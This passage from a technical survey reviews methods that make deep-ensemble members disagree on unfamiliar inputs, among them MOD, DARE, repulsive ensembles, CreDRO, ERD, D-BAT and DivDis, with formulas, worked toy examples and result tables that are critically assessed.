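The adversarial variant, MOD-Adv, searches for places where the members wrongly agree. It moves each random input one step in the direction that lowers the variance and applies the reward at the new position. This can double the computation. It also works only for continuous features, since a letter in a DNA sequence can't change by a small amount. Another version, MOD-in, applies the reward at the training inputs and closely resembles negative correlation learning.

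Jain and colleagues recommend the largest λ that doesn't worsen the loss on familiar validation data. This protects predictions on familiar inputs but doesn't determine how much disagreement is right elsewhere. In the two-weight model, the validation data also have $x_1=x_2$, so every λ meets this criterion. A related problem arises in the one-dimensional example, where λ = 3 left the ensemble confident near the data and suitably uncertain away from it. With λ = 10, the ensemble was uncertain everywhere, although its average predictions near the data stayed accurate.

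They didn't always follow the recommendation in their experiments. When they used the ensembles to search for DNA sequences, they chose the λ with the best validation NLL, which can be smaller than the largest λ that does no harm.

### Where MOD helps and where it doesn't

Jain and colleagues tested four-member ensembles. Their protein-binding task used 38 datasets, each recording how strongly one protein binds to about 32,000 short DNA sequences. They trained on 300 sequences and held out either the 10% that bind most strongly or those in which more than 80% of the letters are G or C. For age prediction, they trained on 2,000 photographs of men and held out the oldest 10% of people. The table shows the NLL (lower is better) on the held-out groups.

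| Method | Strongest binding | Rich in G and C | Oldest people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 0.749 | −0.694 | 1.310 |
| Plain ensemble with adversarial training | 0.744 | −0.701 | 1.235 |
| Negative correlation learning | 0.736 | −0.681 | 1.173 |
| MOD-in | 0.733 | −0.695 | 1.263 |
| MOD | 0.715 | −0.701 | 1.129 |
| MOD-R | 0.723 | −0.696 | 1.185 |
| MOD-Adv | not tested | not tested | 1.155 |

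MOD beat the plain ensemble for 26 of the 38 proteins on the strongest-binding sequences, but for only 20 on sequences rich in G and C, where adversarial training did as well as MOD on average.

In age prediction, negative correlation learning achieved about three quarters of MOD's improvement without using random inputs. MOD-in, which is nearly the same method, achieved only a quarter. The NLL had a standard deviation of about 0.2 between runs, so even averages over 20 runs don't clearly distinguish the methods.

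MOD also beat the plain ensemble on six of nine small public datasets, with the highest 5% of target values held out. But it had the lowest NLL of the seven methods on only one. Most of the average gain came from Boston house prices, where the NLL fell from 1.59 to 0.57 and varied greatly between runs. On the other eight, MOD's NLL ranged from 0.20 better than the plain ensemble's to 0.10 worse.

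A more practical test was to search for the sequence that binds most strongly to a protein. Each of the 30 rounds measured the ten sequences with the highest sum of predicted binding and standard deviation between ensemble members. Searching with MOD came closer to the best sequence than searching with a plain ensemble for 26 of 38 proteins, and closer than searching with negative correlation learning for 20 of them.

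Most of the held-out groups consist of inputs with extreme target values, where errors tend to be large. A larger predicted variance then lowers the NLL almost automatically, as in the earlier example with an error of 2. A plain ensemble with its variance multiplied by a constant would have been a useful baseline. The study also didn't measure AUROC, so it doesn't show whether MOD's variance separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

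### Training members in sequence against noise

Tiulpin and Blaschko (2021), in *Greedy Bayesian Posterior Approximation with Deep Ensembles*, did test detection. They also compare members on random inputs, but train them one after another. The first member is an ordinary network. Each later member $k$ minimises its own loss plus

$$\ln\sum_{j<k}\exp\Big(-\frac{\lambda}{M}\,\mathbb E_{x\sim Q}\|f_k(x)-f_j(x)\|^2\Big),$$

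while the earlier members stay fixed. The nearest earlier member has the most influence. Suppose that λ/M = 1 and the average squared distances to two earlier members are 1 and 9, which makes the term about −1. Increasing the larger distance from 9 to 16 changes it by less than 0.001, but increasing the smaller one from 1 to 2 lowers it to about −2. A reward for total variance would favour the first change, even though it leaves two members close together.

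The aim is to cover the Bayesian posterior, the distribution over all networks that remain plausible given the data. Each ensemble member represents one bump in an estimate of this distribution. Tiulpin and Blaschko prove that adding members has diminishing returns, so a new member improves a small set at least as much as it improves any larger set containing that small set. For problems of this type, a known step-by-step algorithm achieves at least about 37% of the best possible improvement over the worst set of members. This guarantee is weak if the worst set is very bad, and they acknowledge that its exact value is hard to determine for neural networks.

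For $Q$, they use normally distributed noise centred on the average training image, with a much wider spread than the data. They multiply the variance by five in the paper's text but the standard deviation by five in its formula, so anyone reimplementing the method would need to check the code. When computing the diversity term, they freeze the batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal values. To set λ, they try values from 0.001 to 10 and look for the largest that doesn't harm performance on familiar test images.

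The method takes 74% to 89% more computing time than training the same eleven members as a plain ensemble on one processor. The practical disadvantage is larger because the members of a plain ensemble can train in parallel. With a small 20-layer network, the method gave no substantial improvement, and large values of λ made training diverge.

### Noise and realistic images

With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, a 164-layer network's average AUROC over ten unfamiliar sets rose from 79% to 88%. Four of these sets contain synthetic images, such as uniform noise and random blobs, and the other six contain real images. The table averages the published results separately for the two groups to show where the improvement came from. Its last column is the share of familiar images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the real unfamiliar ones. This differs from the FPR@95 defined earlier,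 which counts unfamiliar images that the detector accepts.

| Network | AUROC, synthetic sets | AUROC, real sets | Familiar images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 164-layer ResNet | 76% → 97% | 81% → 82% | 54% → 60% |
| VGG16 | 89% → 98% | 79% → 83% | 58% → 55% |
| Wide ResNet | 90% → 98% | 83% → 86% | 47% → 46% |

Most of the gain came from recognising synthetic images. For the 164-layer network, AUROC rose from 51% to 100% on uniform noise but fell from 80% to 78% on CIFAR-10 photographs, which resemble the familiar ones. The largest gain on real images was for VGG16 on close-ups of textures, where AUROC rose from 73% to 86%. These close-ups probably resemble noise more than photographs of objects do.

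Random images cover very little of what a camera could record. The average brightness of a uniform noise image with 3,072 values is almost always between 0.49 and 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, while photographs range from nearly black to nearly white. Neighbouring pixels are also unrelated in noise but usually similar in photographs. A network can therefore get the full diversity reward if its members disagree whenever they detect the speckled texture of noise, even if they still agree on a photograph of an animal that was not in the training data.

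The objection is weaker for inputs with a simple structure. In the protein-binding task, every random string of letters is a possible DNA sequence, and about one in ten belongs to the strongest-binding group. So the random inputs included the kind of input that Jain and colleagues used to test the ensemble.

Tiulpin and Blaschko also used noise to improve results on handwritten digits. A plain ensemble of three members had an AUROC of only 9% on random black-and-white pixels, meaning it was usually less uncertain about noise than about digits. Their method raised this to 100%, and raised AUROC on pictures of clothing from 89% to 99%.

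Replacing the noise with CIFAR-10 photographs for the 164-layer network reduced the share of familiar images flagged from 59% to 51%, averaged over the other five real sets. The plain ensemble flagged 54%. But the change required a collection of unlabelled images and made detection of house numbers worse.

### Large weights under a cap on the loss

Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles (DARE) avoid the choice of artificial inputs. de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification*, make each member's weights as large as the training data allow. This is the reverse of the usual penalty on large weights. Each member minimises

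$$\text{training loss}-s\cdot\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\ln\theta_k^2,$$

where $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$ are its weights. The switch $s$ is 1 while the training loss is at or below a cap τ and 0 when it is above. If the growing weights damage the fit, the reward switches off until ordinary training has repaired it.

The reasoning is that some internal units respond little to familiar inputs, so large weights on their outputs barely increase the training loss. If an unfamiliar input activates such a unit, the large weights amplify the unit's output differently in each ensemble member.

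For a linear model, de Mathelin and colleagues derive how much each weight varies between members. Let $v_k$ be the average square of feature $k$ in the training data and $\theta_k^*$ its true weight. A variance of $\sigma_k^2$ in that weight raises the expected loss by $v_k\sigma_k^2$, and the cap limits the total increase. Under their assumptions, the best allocation is

$$\sigma_k^2=\max\Big(\frac{c}{v_k}-\theta_k^{*2},\,0\Big),$$

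where the constant $c$ uses up the allowance. Suppose that two features have average squares of 1 and 0.01, neither affects the target, and the allowance is 0.02. Their weights then have variances of 0.01 and 1. If one feature is 1 and the other is 0, the variance of the prediction is 0.01 when the first feature is the active one and 1 when the second is. For the first feature, 1 is a normal value, but for the second it is ten times the usual size.

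The formula also implies that a shift in a strongly predictive feature could go unnoticed. If the true weight of the first feature is 1, its variance drops to zero, so the members agree about that feature however extreme its value becomes.

De Mathelin and colleagues note that all members could in theory reach the same solution, although this never happened in their experiments. It can happen in the two-weight model. The members with $d=0.4$ and $d=-0.6$ have weights of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8). The logarithm rewards growth in the smaller weight more, so both members move towards equal weights and their disagreement disappears. A member with weights of (1.2, −0.2) moves away from equal weights because its negative weight becomes more negative, and its output at (2, 0) grows as long as training continues.

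The researchers set τ to 1.25 times the plain ensemble's validation loss. This works only for positive losses. In regression the NLL can be negative, and if the plain ensemble's loss is −1, τ becomes −1.25, which is stricter than what the plain ensemble achieved. Adding a fixed allowance to the plain ensemble's loss avoids the problem.

Their main regression test was counting vehicles in traffic camera pictures, using features from a pre-trained image network. DARE lowered the NLL from 6.04 to 3.64 on pictures from new cameras, and from 3.66 to 2.99 on pictures with a bus blocking the view. In bad weather, the NLL rose slightly, from 2.25 to 2.33. DARE also raised the NLL on familiar pictures, from 1.03 to 1.18 in the camera test and from 0.89 to 1.06 in the bus test. The researchers tuned several competing methods on familiar validation data but allowed DARE to lose some accuracy there,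 so the comparison favours DARE.

The method needed larger changes for classification. The softmax function turns large scores into confident probabilities, so large weights made the networks overconfident on unfamiliar images. De Mathelin and colleagues removed the softmax and trained with squared error. Convolutional layers, the standard layers for images, also limited the method because they have fewer weights to enlarge, so for CIFAR-10 they trained five small networks on features from a single pre-trained network. The table gives AUROC, with the familiar data named first.

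| Method | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Clothing, CIFAR-10 | Clothing, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, usual loss | 90.9% | 86.4% | 89.7% | 62.7% |
| Plain, squared error | 85.9% | 77.7% | 96.5% | 93.0% |
| DARE, squared error | 92.6% | 82.7% | 97.7% | 97.4% |

In every column, DARE beat the plain ensemble trained with the same loss. But most of its large gain on clothing and digits came from squared error and the matching uncertainty score. On CIFAR-100, the hardest test for a CIFAR-10 model, the ordinary plain ensemble still did better than DARE.

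### Repulsion between members

D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, add a force that pushes members apart when they come close. They measure the similarity of two members by a kernel, such as $k_{ij}=\exp(-\|\theta_i-\theta_j\|^2/h)$, which is 1 for identical weights and approaches 0 for distant ones. At each step, member $i$ moves in the direction

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\ln p(\theta_i\mid\text{data})-\frac{\sum_j\nabla_{\theta_i}k_{ij}}{\sum_j k_{ij}}.$$

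The first part improves the fit and keeps the weights plausible under the prior. The second is the repulsion, which for two members equals $\frac{2}{h}(\theta_1-\theta_2)\frac{k_{12}}{1+k_{12}}$ and fades once their distance is large compared with $\sqrt h$. A reward for variance instead pushes members harder as they move apart. Repulsion also makes the members spread out to represent the width of the posterior, when they would otherwise only move toward its peaks.

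A second version of the method compares the members' outputs instead of their weights, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the order of a network's weights but not its output. The designer must again decide which inputs to use for the comparison.

Tiulpin and Blaschko add two practical objections to methods that push members' outputs apart. These methods train all the members at the same time, which requires a lot of parallel hardware, and they usually leave out batch normalisation and data augmentation, which lack a Bayesian interpretation but improve results. Tiulpin and Blaschko gave these objections as their reason for not comparing such methods with their own, so their experiments don't show which works better.

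### Fixed random priors

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) build the disagreement into each member. The member's prediction is

$$f_m(x)=g_m(x)+\kappa\,p_m(x),$$

where $p_m$ is a randomly initialised network that never trains and κ sets its scale. Training adjusts only $g_m$, so that the sum fits the data. At the training inputs, $g_m$ learns to cancel the random part. Elsewhere the data don't force it to, and each member keeps some of its own random function.

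In the two-weight model, let the fixed part be $a_1x_1+a_2x_2$ and the trainable weights start at zero. Training changes both trainable weights equally, so the output at (2, 0) is $1+a_1-a_2$. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are independent normal variables with standard deviation τ, the variance between members is $2\tau^2$, which is the exact Bayesian answer for that prior. Unlike in a plain ensemble, a penalty on large trainable weights doesn't remove this disagreement, because it can't change $a_1$ or $a_2$.

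The size of the disagreement now depends on an explicit choice, κ, instead of a starting scale chosen for stable training. We still can't tell from the data whether κ is right for distant inputs. In a deep network, another risk is that $g_m$ learns a general rule for cancelling $p_m$ and applies it to unfamiliar inputs as well.

The method came from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error and can use disagreement to decide what to explore. Success at exploration doesn't show that the disagreement would detect unfamiliar images. A closely related method, the anchored ensemble, penalises the distance between each member's weights and its own random anchor. When the penalty is small, it gives the same answer in the two-weight model.

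### Varying the assumed shift

The members of an ensemble can also differ in which training data they emphasise. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) train each member for a different amount of change in the data between training and use. Their method, CreDRO, uses distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss under the least favourable reweighting of the training examples. If no example may have more than $1/\delta$ times its normal weight, this reweighting gives that maximum weight to the fraction $\delta$ of examples with the highest losses and no weight to the rest. For losses of 4, 2, 1 and 1 and $\delta = 0.5$, the objective is the average of 4 and 2, which is 3, whereas the ordinary average of all four losses is 2.

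Each member computes the loss for every example in a batch and trains on a fixed share of them, those with the highest loss. With five members and the default settings, the shares are 50%, 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100%. These hard examples may come from groups that are rare in the training data, so concentrating on them imitates a shift towards those groups.

Reweighting the training examples can only imitate shifts towards inputs that the training data already contain. In the two-weight model, the two inputs are equal in every training example, so no reweighting changes the disagreement at (2, 0), which still comes entirely from the random starting weights.

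CreDRO also changes the uncertainty score, computing it from a credal set, which is a set of plausible probability distributions. For each class, Wang and colleagues take the lowest and highest probability given by any member, and the set contains every distribution within these limits. The score is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest. If one member predicts (0.9, 0.1) and another (0.5, 0.5), the score is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. With 19 members at (0.9, 0.1) and one at (0.5, 0.5), the score is still 0.368, but the mutual information falls from 0.102 to 0.023. The credal score is therefore more sensitive to a single member that disagrees with the rest, whether that member is right or badly trained.

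The researchers trained 20 members on CIFAR-10. Their results for CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar set separate the effects of the training method and the score:

| Training | AUROC, mutual information | AUROC, credal score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.6% | 91.6% |
| Hardest examples | 91.6% | 92.5% |

Changing only the score gave an ordinary ensemble about half of the improvement. The full method also raised AUROC from 94.8% to 97.4% on house numbers and from 92.9% to 96.4% on clothing. Its averaged predictions were more accurate as well (96.4% compared with 95.7%).

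The training method's benefit may not come from varying the assumed shift. Wang and colleagues raised the smallest fraction from 50% to 90% in a five-member ensemble, so every member trained on nearly all the data. AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 91.4% in both cases. They interpret this as robustness to the setting, but it could also mean that the range of fractions matters little.

Hard examples can also be mislabelled ones. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by changing 20% of the training labels at random. AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell to 83.6% when high-loss examples got extra weight, but this was still higher than the 78.9% when randomly chosen examples did, or the 81.7% from a plain ensemble with the credal score. Choosing examples by loss therefore helped even when many labels were wrong.

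With five members, training took only 5% longer than for a plain ensemble. Calculating the scores took about 60 times as long as making the predictions, because each input needs its own search for the highest and lowest entropy.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What differs between members | Extra cost | Main setting | Networks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | Predictions on random inputs | An extra batch at each step; up to double the time for MOD-Adv | λ | Four small networks |
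| Greedy approximation | Outputs on noise | 74–89% more computation, and no parallel training | λ and the width of the noise | Eleven large image networks |
| DARE | Large weights, with no direct comparison | Little | The cap τ | Five small fully connected networks |
| Repulsion | Weights, or outputs at chosen inputs | All members train together | Kernel width $h$ | Five small fully connected networks, in the re-test below |
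| Random priors | A fixed random function | A second network for each member, also at prediction | Scale κ | Reinforcement-learning agents |
| CreDRO | Share of hard examples | About 5% more training time, and slow scoring | Smallest share | Up to 20 ResNet-18 networks; also a ResNet-50 |

De Mathelin and colleagues retested three of the older methods alongside DARE. The first three columns show NLL on the shifted traffic images, and the last two show AUROC.

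| Method | New cameras | Bus in view | Bad weather | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Clothing, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 6.04 | 3.66 | 2.25 | 86.4% | 62.7% |
| MOD | 6.24 | 3.66 | 2.32 | 86.3% | 60.8% |
| Repulsion | 5.05 | 3.67 | 2.22 | 86.4% | 70.9% |
| Anchored ensemble | 6.03 | 3.86 | 2.25 | 86.5% | 68.7% |

MOD was no better than a plain ensemble in any of these tests. Repulsion helped with new cameras and perhaps with digits, where results varied by about six points between runs. These results are weaker evidence than an independent replication, because de Mathelin and colleagues were promoting a competing method. Their test on clothing and digits follows D'Angelo and Fortuin's set-up, but they added the other tests in the table themselves. The favourable results for the greedy method, DARE and CreDRO come from the teams that proposed them.

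For an existing ensemble of image classifiers, the credal score is the easiest of these ideas to try because it needs no retraining. If that isn't enough, training on the hardest examples adds little computation and is supported by evidence from realistic networks. MOD is more suitable for regression with few input features or short sequences, where random samples can resemble real inputs. DARE is an option for small fully connected networks when some loss of accuracy on familiar data is acceptable. In each case, validation loss on familiar data can show whether ordinary predictions have become worse, but choosing a strength that improves detection of unfamiliar inputs requires at least some realistic examples of them.

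## Encouraging disagreement on unlabelled data

Many systems collect inputs faster than people can label them. A hospital that uses a network to diagnose X-rays gathers a batch of unlabelled images every week, and in an outbreak some will show a disease missing from the training data. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022) use this example in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* to argue for training on such batches. With such a batch, a designer no longer needs to guess what unfamiliar inputs look like. But many of the images may show known diseases, and nobody has marked which ones show the new disease. Rewarding disagreement on the whole batch would therefore make the ensemble's members disagree on familiar inputs too.

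### Arbitrary labels and early stopping

Țifrea and colleagues call their method ensembles with regularised disagreement (ERD). Each member learns a different arbitrary label for the unlabelled batch, and training stops before the members apply these labels to familiar inputs.

1. Train one network on the labelled data in the usual way.
2. Make one copy for each member, and choose a different known class for each copy.
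3. Label every input in the batch with the member's chosen class, whatever the input shows.
4. Fine-tune each copy on the labelled data and the relabelled batch together, and keep the version with the highest accuracy on familiar validation data.
5. Score a new input by the average distance between the members' predictions,

$$\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac12\sum_c\big|p_i(c)-p_j(c)\big|,$$

which is 0 if all members make the same prediction and 1 if each puts all its probability on a different class.

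In one experiment, five classes of CIFAR-10 were familiar and the other five were novel. Each familiar class had about 4,000 labelled images and another 500 in the unlabelled batch. The ensemble member trained to label the whole batch "cat" gets 500 aeroplanes with the wrong label, but also about 4,000 similar ones with the right label. To fit the wrong labels it has to memorise exceptions, which networks usually do late in training. The batch also contains 2,500 novel images, such as frogs. The member learns to label these "cat" early, because no frogs in its training data have a different label. For a while, the members agree on familiar images, which they all label correctly, and disagree on novel ones, to which each gives its own arbitrary label.

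A fall in validation accuracy marks the end of this period. It occurs because a member that starts to memorise the exceptions also gives its arbitrary label to some familiar validation images. When the familiar inputs were pictures of the digits 0 to 4 on house numbers, accuracy fell after seven passes through the data. The stopping rule therefore needs no examples labelled as novel.

### What the proof requires

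Țifrea and colleagues prove that a suitable stopping point exists in a simplified setting with the following conditions:

- The labelled data and the relabelled batch together form tight clusters of similar size. Each cluster belongs to one class, and clusters of different classes lie well apart.
- Novel inputs don't share a cluster with familiar inputs whose true label differs from the arbitrary one.
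- Only a small share of the labels in each cluster are wrong.
- The network is very wide, has two layers and trains only the first of them, by gradient descent on the squared error.

After a certain number of steps, such a network very probably gives the right cluster label to every point near a cluster's centre. This includes points that were not in the batch, so the ensemble can also flag later inputs of the same kind.

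The proof requires that at most $1/(4(C-1))$ of the labels be wrong for $C$ known classes, which is 6.25% for five classes. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, about 500 of the 4,500 aeroplanes (11%) had the wrong label. If the clusters match the classes, the proof does not cover this experiment, and its success is an empirical finding. This limit also explains why a very large batch can be harmful. If the batch contained as many familiar images as the labelled data, half the labels in most clusters would be wrong, leaving no clear majority for early stopping to preserve.

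### Results on new classes

The table compares ERD with a plain ensemble and with a "batch classifier", a single network trained to distinguish the labelled data from the batch, also with early stopping. The figures are AUROC on new images from the same mixture as the batch. Half of these new images are novel.

| Familiar and novel classes | Plain ensemble, five members | Batch classifier | ERD, three members |
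|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, digits 0–4 and 5–9 | 92% | 81% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10, five and five | 80% | 85% | 89% |
| CIFAR-100, fifty and fifty | 78% | 66% | 81% |

The plain ensemble never used the batch, so comparing ERD with it can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the extra data. The batch classifier is the fairer comparison. On CIFAR-10 it achieved more than half of ERD's improvement, but on the other two datasets it did worse than the plain ensemble. Access to the batch alone therefore doesn't explain ERD's results.

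The false alarm rates remain high. A threshold that catches 95% of the novel images would also flag 43% of familiar CIFAR-10 images and 59% of familiar CIFAR-100 images, compared with 61% and 65% for the plain ensemble.

ERD also depends on scoring inputs by the distance between the members' predictions. With five members, this score gave an average AUROC of 94% over six pairs of datasets, while the total entropy, which is the entropy of the members' average prediction, gave 77%. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and house numbers as the novel inputs, the distance reached 100% and total entropy fell to 36%, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because the total entropy has a low maximum on novel inputs. If five members are each certain of a different class, it is ln 5, or 1.61. A familiar image for which all the members spread their probability evenly over ten classes has an entropy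 of 2.30, so it gets a higher novelty score even though the members agree. For plain ensembles, the two scores performed almost equally well.

On a set of medical benchmarks, ERD averaged an AUROC of 91%, compared with 85% for the best baseline. This average includes easy cases in which the unfamiliar images came from a different medical field. For unseen diseases in one collection of chest X-rays, a five-member ERD ensemble reached only 46%, even though it was tested on the same unlabelled batch used in training, which contained those diseases. In a second collection it reached 77%. Țifrea and colleagues explain that the members learn the arbitrary labels more slowly when novel images closely resemble familiar ones, so early stopping may end training before they have learned them.

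### Two features that predict the same label

ERD can detect an unfamiliar input even if all its members predict it wrongly. Two other methods instead train members to rely on different features, so that one member may still be right when conditions change.

Suppose the labelled photographs show only cows on grass and camels on sand. The animal and the background predict the label equally well. If the background is easier to learn, every member of a plain ensemble may rely on it and call a cow in the desert a camel. A model that uses the animal and one that uses the background would disagree on unlabelled photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass, so these photographs can be used to tell the two apart.

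Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, do this with D-BAT, short for "diversity by disagreement training". The first member trains normally. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of "camel" according to the first and second members. The second member then minimises

$$\text{training loss}+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\text{unlabelled}}\Big[-\ln\big(p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2\big)\Big].$$

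The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that two labels differ when one is drawn from each member's prediction. If $p_1=0.9$, the penalty is 1.71 for $p_2=0.9$ and 0.20 for $p_2=0.1$. When there are more than two classes, the penalty keeps the class that one member prefers and combines all the others into a single alternative.

If the first member is certain of the background rule, then $p_1$ is 1 on sand and 0 on grass. For a cow on sand, the penalty becomes $-\ln(1-p_2)$, which is lowest when the second member predicts "cow". For a camel on grass, it becomes $-\ln p_2$, which is lowest when the second member predicts "camel". The labelled photographs settle the other two cases:

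| Photograph | Labelled examples | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Yes | Cow | Cow |
| Camel on sand | Yes | Camel | Camel |
| Cow on sand | No | Camel | Cow |
| Camel on grass | No | Cow | Camel |

The second member has learnt to recognise the animal. Pagliardini and colleagues prove this result for any two such features, provided the first member uses only one of them and the unlabelled data contain both conflicting combinations.

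ERD would produce a different pair. One member labels the whole batch "cow" and so predicts "camel" only for a camel on sand. The other predicts "cow" only for a cow on grass. They disagree on both conflicting photographs. This is enough to flag the photographs, but neither member has learnt the correct rule.

Real images also allow solutions that the toy case does not. If the unlabelled photographs come from a different camera, the second member can keep the background rule and reverse it whenever it detects that camera. It then gets the full reward without learning anything about animals, and the disagreement may disappear on photographs from a third camera. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails this way when telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning a second feature. Larger networks find such shortcuts more easily and needed a smaller λ.

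Familiar inputs in the unlabelled data cause another problem, because D-BAT rewards disagreement on them as well. In the toy case, suppose that a fraction $f$ of the unlabelled photographs show the familiar combinations. For these, the second member's best probability for the correct label is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+\lambda f}.$$

With λ = 1 and 90% familiar photographs, $p$ is 0.53, so the second member is barely better than a guess. Lowering λ to 0.01 raises $p$ to 0.99. This is consistent with the values of λ that Pagliardini and colleagues had to use, which ranged from 1 to 0.000001. The smallest was for tumour images, where the unlabelled data were close to the training data.

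"Agree to Disagree" also tested uncertainty estimation. It trained four-member ensembles on five classes of CIFAR-10, and D-BAT used the other five classes as unlabelled data, with λ = 0.2. On CIFAR-100 images, plain ensembles often gave their top class a probability above 0.9, whereas most of D-BAT's top-class probabilities were below 0.7. D-BAT was slightly less accurate on the classes it had learnt (91.2% against 92%). However, the plain ensembles had no access to the five extra classes. Confidence was also reported only for unfamiliar images, so an ensemble that was less confident about everything could give the same result. An AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar images would have been more informative.

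### Making the members' predictions independent

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, object to rewarding direct opposition. A member that reverses another's answer on every unlabelled input disagrees with it completely but still depends on the same feature. Their method, DivDis, instead makes the predictions statistically independent. It trains several prediction heads at the same time on one shared network and penalises

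$$I=\sum_{a,b}P(a,b)\ln\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}$$

for each pair of heads. Here $P(a,b)$ is the share of unlabelled inputs for which one head predicts $a$ and the other $b$. This is also a mutual information, but it isn't the mutual information score used for detection. It measures how much one head's answers reveal about the other's across many inputs, so a low value means that the heads are diverse.

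In the toy case, suppose the unlabelled data contain equal numbers of all four combinations. When the background head predicts "camel", the animal head is equally likely to predict either class, so $I$ is zero. If both heads use the background, $I=0.69$. The penalty therefore favours heads that use different features.

If the unlabelled data contain only cows on sand and camels on grass, the two heads always give opposite answers. Each answer then determines the other, so $I$ is 0.69, as high as for two identical heads. Pagliardini and colleagues use a case like this to argue that mutual information is the wrong measure. Lee and colleagues show it working on unlabelled data that contain all the combinations of animal and background. Both papers are right about their own examples, and the choice of penalty depends on how many of the unlabelled inputs are ambiguous. If the animal and background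 conflict in 10% of the photographs, $I$ is 0.37 for the background and animal heads, which is still lower than for identical heads.

A head could also reach $I=0$ by giving the same answer for every unlabelled input. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues add a second penalty that keeps the overall proportions of labels each head predicts close to an expected distribution, such as the proportions in the labelled data. This is risky if the actual proportions are very different from the expected ones.

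After training, DivDis ranks the unlabelled inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ. A person labels the few inputs at the top of the ranking, and DivDis keeps the head that predicts the most of these labels correctly. In the toy case, labelling a single cow on sand would be enough to choose between the heads. The experiments used 16 labels by default.

An experiment with birds shows that the first stage is necessary. In the training data, waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds over land. DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, while a plain ensemble reached 34.8%. Using the same few labels to choose the better member of the plain ensemble raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, so neither member had learnt to ignore the background.

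DivDis did less well on pictures of celebrities, where the misleading feature was common but didn't match the label in every training example. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, while an older method that gives extra weight to examples misclassified by a first network reached 81.1% when its settings were tuned with labels for each group, but only 40.6% when they were tuned for average accuracy. DivDis uses disagreement to find informative labels and then discards all but one head. Its experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show how well the heads' disagreement would detect new classes.

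### Random labels on familiar inputs

Unlabelled data can also come from the training distribution, when a team has collected many examples but labelled only a few. In *Something for (almost) nothing*, Pitas and Arbel (2023) use such data to make ensemble members differ. For each unlabelled input, they give every member a different random label. Each member then trains on the correctly labelled data and, with weight λ, on its own random labels, so λ = 0 gives a plain ensemble. The members can train in parallel.

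ERD stops before its members fit wrong labels on familiar inputs, but here the members fit them on purpose. The justification is an upper limit on the ensemble's expected NLL for new familiar inputs, which holds with high probability:

$$\text{average training NLL of the members}-kV+\text{a penalty for large weights},$$

where $k$ is between 0 and 1, and $V$ is half the variance between members in the probability of the true class, averaged over the unlabelled inputs.

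Computing $V$ seems to require the true labels, but random labelling fixes its expected value. With $M$ members and $C$ classes, the true label is among the $M$ drawn labels with probability $M/C$. If it is, and the members fit their labels perfectly, one member gives the true class a probability of 1 and the others give it 0. The variance is then $\frac1M\big(1-\frac1M\big)$. If the true label isn't among them, every member gives it 0 and the variance is zero. Therefore

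$$\mathbb E[V]=\frac12\cdot\frac MC\cdot\frac1M\Big(1-\frac1M\Big)=\frac{M-1}{2CM}.$$

For five members and ten classes, this is 0.04. This value is always below $1/(2C)$, so the variance term can lower the limit by at most 0.05 for ten classes and 0.005 for a hundred. Memorising random labels may also require larger weights, and the penalty for these could easily outweigh such a small gain. The theorem therefore gives little assurance that the method will help, though it is a reason to try it.

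The random labels must also have only a limited effect on new inputs. If there were as many members as classes and the disagreement carried over completely, the averaged prediction would give every class the same probability. Pitas and Arbel suggest choosing λ using validation data. With training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, they report better calibration than plain ensembles, both on familiar data and under common shifts. However, the plain ensembles did not use the unlabelled examples. Self-training, in which an ensemble labels the data and then trains on its own labels, is a stronger baseline. Pitas and Arbel acknowledge that it can greatly improve ensembles but consider it complicated and resource-intensive.

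### Noise in place of unlabelled images

Mehrtens and colleagues proposed Sample Diversity, which also compares members outside the training data, but on images of uniform random noise. It reuses ADP's log-determinant, $\ln\det(Y^\top Y)$, but each column of $Y$ holds one member's raw scores for all classes, scaled to length 1. The reward has a maximum of zero, reached when the columns are all at right angles, and falls without limit as two columns become the same.

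Two members can get the full reward for having raw scores at right angles and still predict the same label. For example, the scores (2, 1, 0) and (1, −2, 0) are at right angles, but after the softmax both favour the first class, with probabilities of 0.67 and 0.71.

Sample Diversity nevertheless improved accuracy on corrupted images more than the terms computed on training data did. In a five-member ensemble, it raised accuracy on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 54.3% to 57.9%, compared with 54.9% for ADP. It also lowered the calibration error on these images from 0.170 to 0.134, though ADP lowered it further, to 0.126. Unlike ADP, it hardly changed the error on clean images. It also raised accuracy on corrupted images by two to three points in two designs whose members share many of their weights. Before measuring calibration, Mehrtens and colleagues rescaled the predictions separately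 for each level of corruption, using labelled test images from that level, which most users would not have.

### Hard training examples at ImageNet scale

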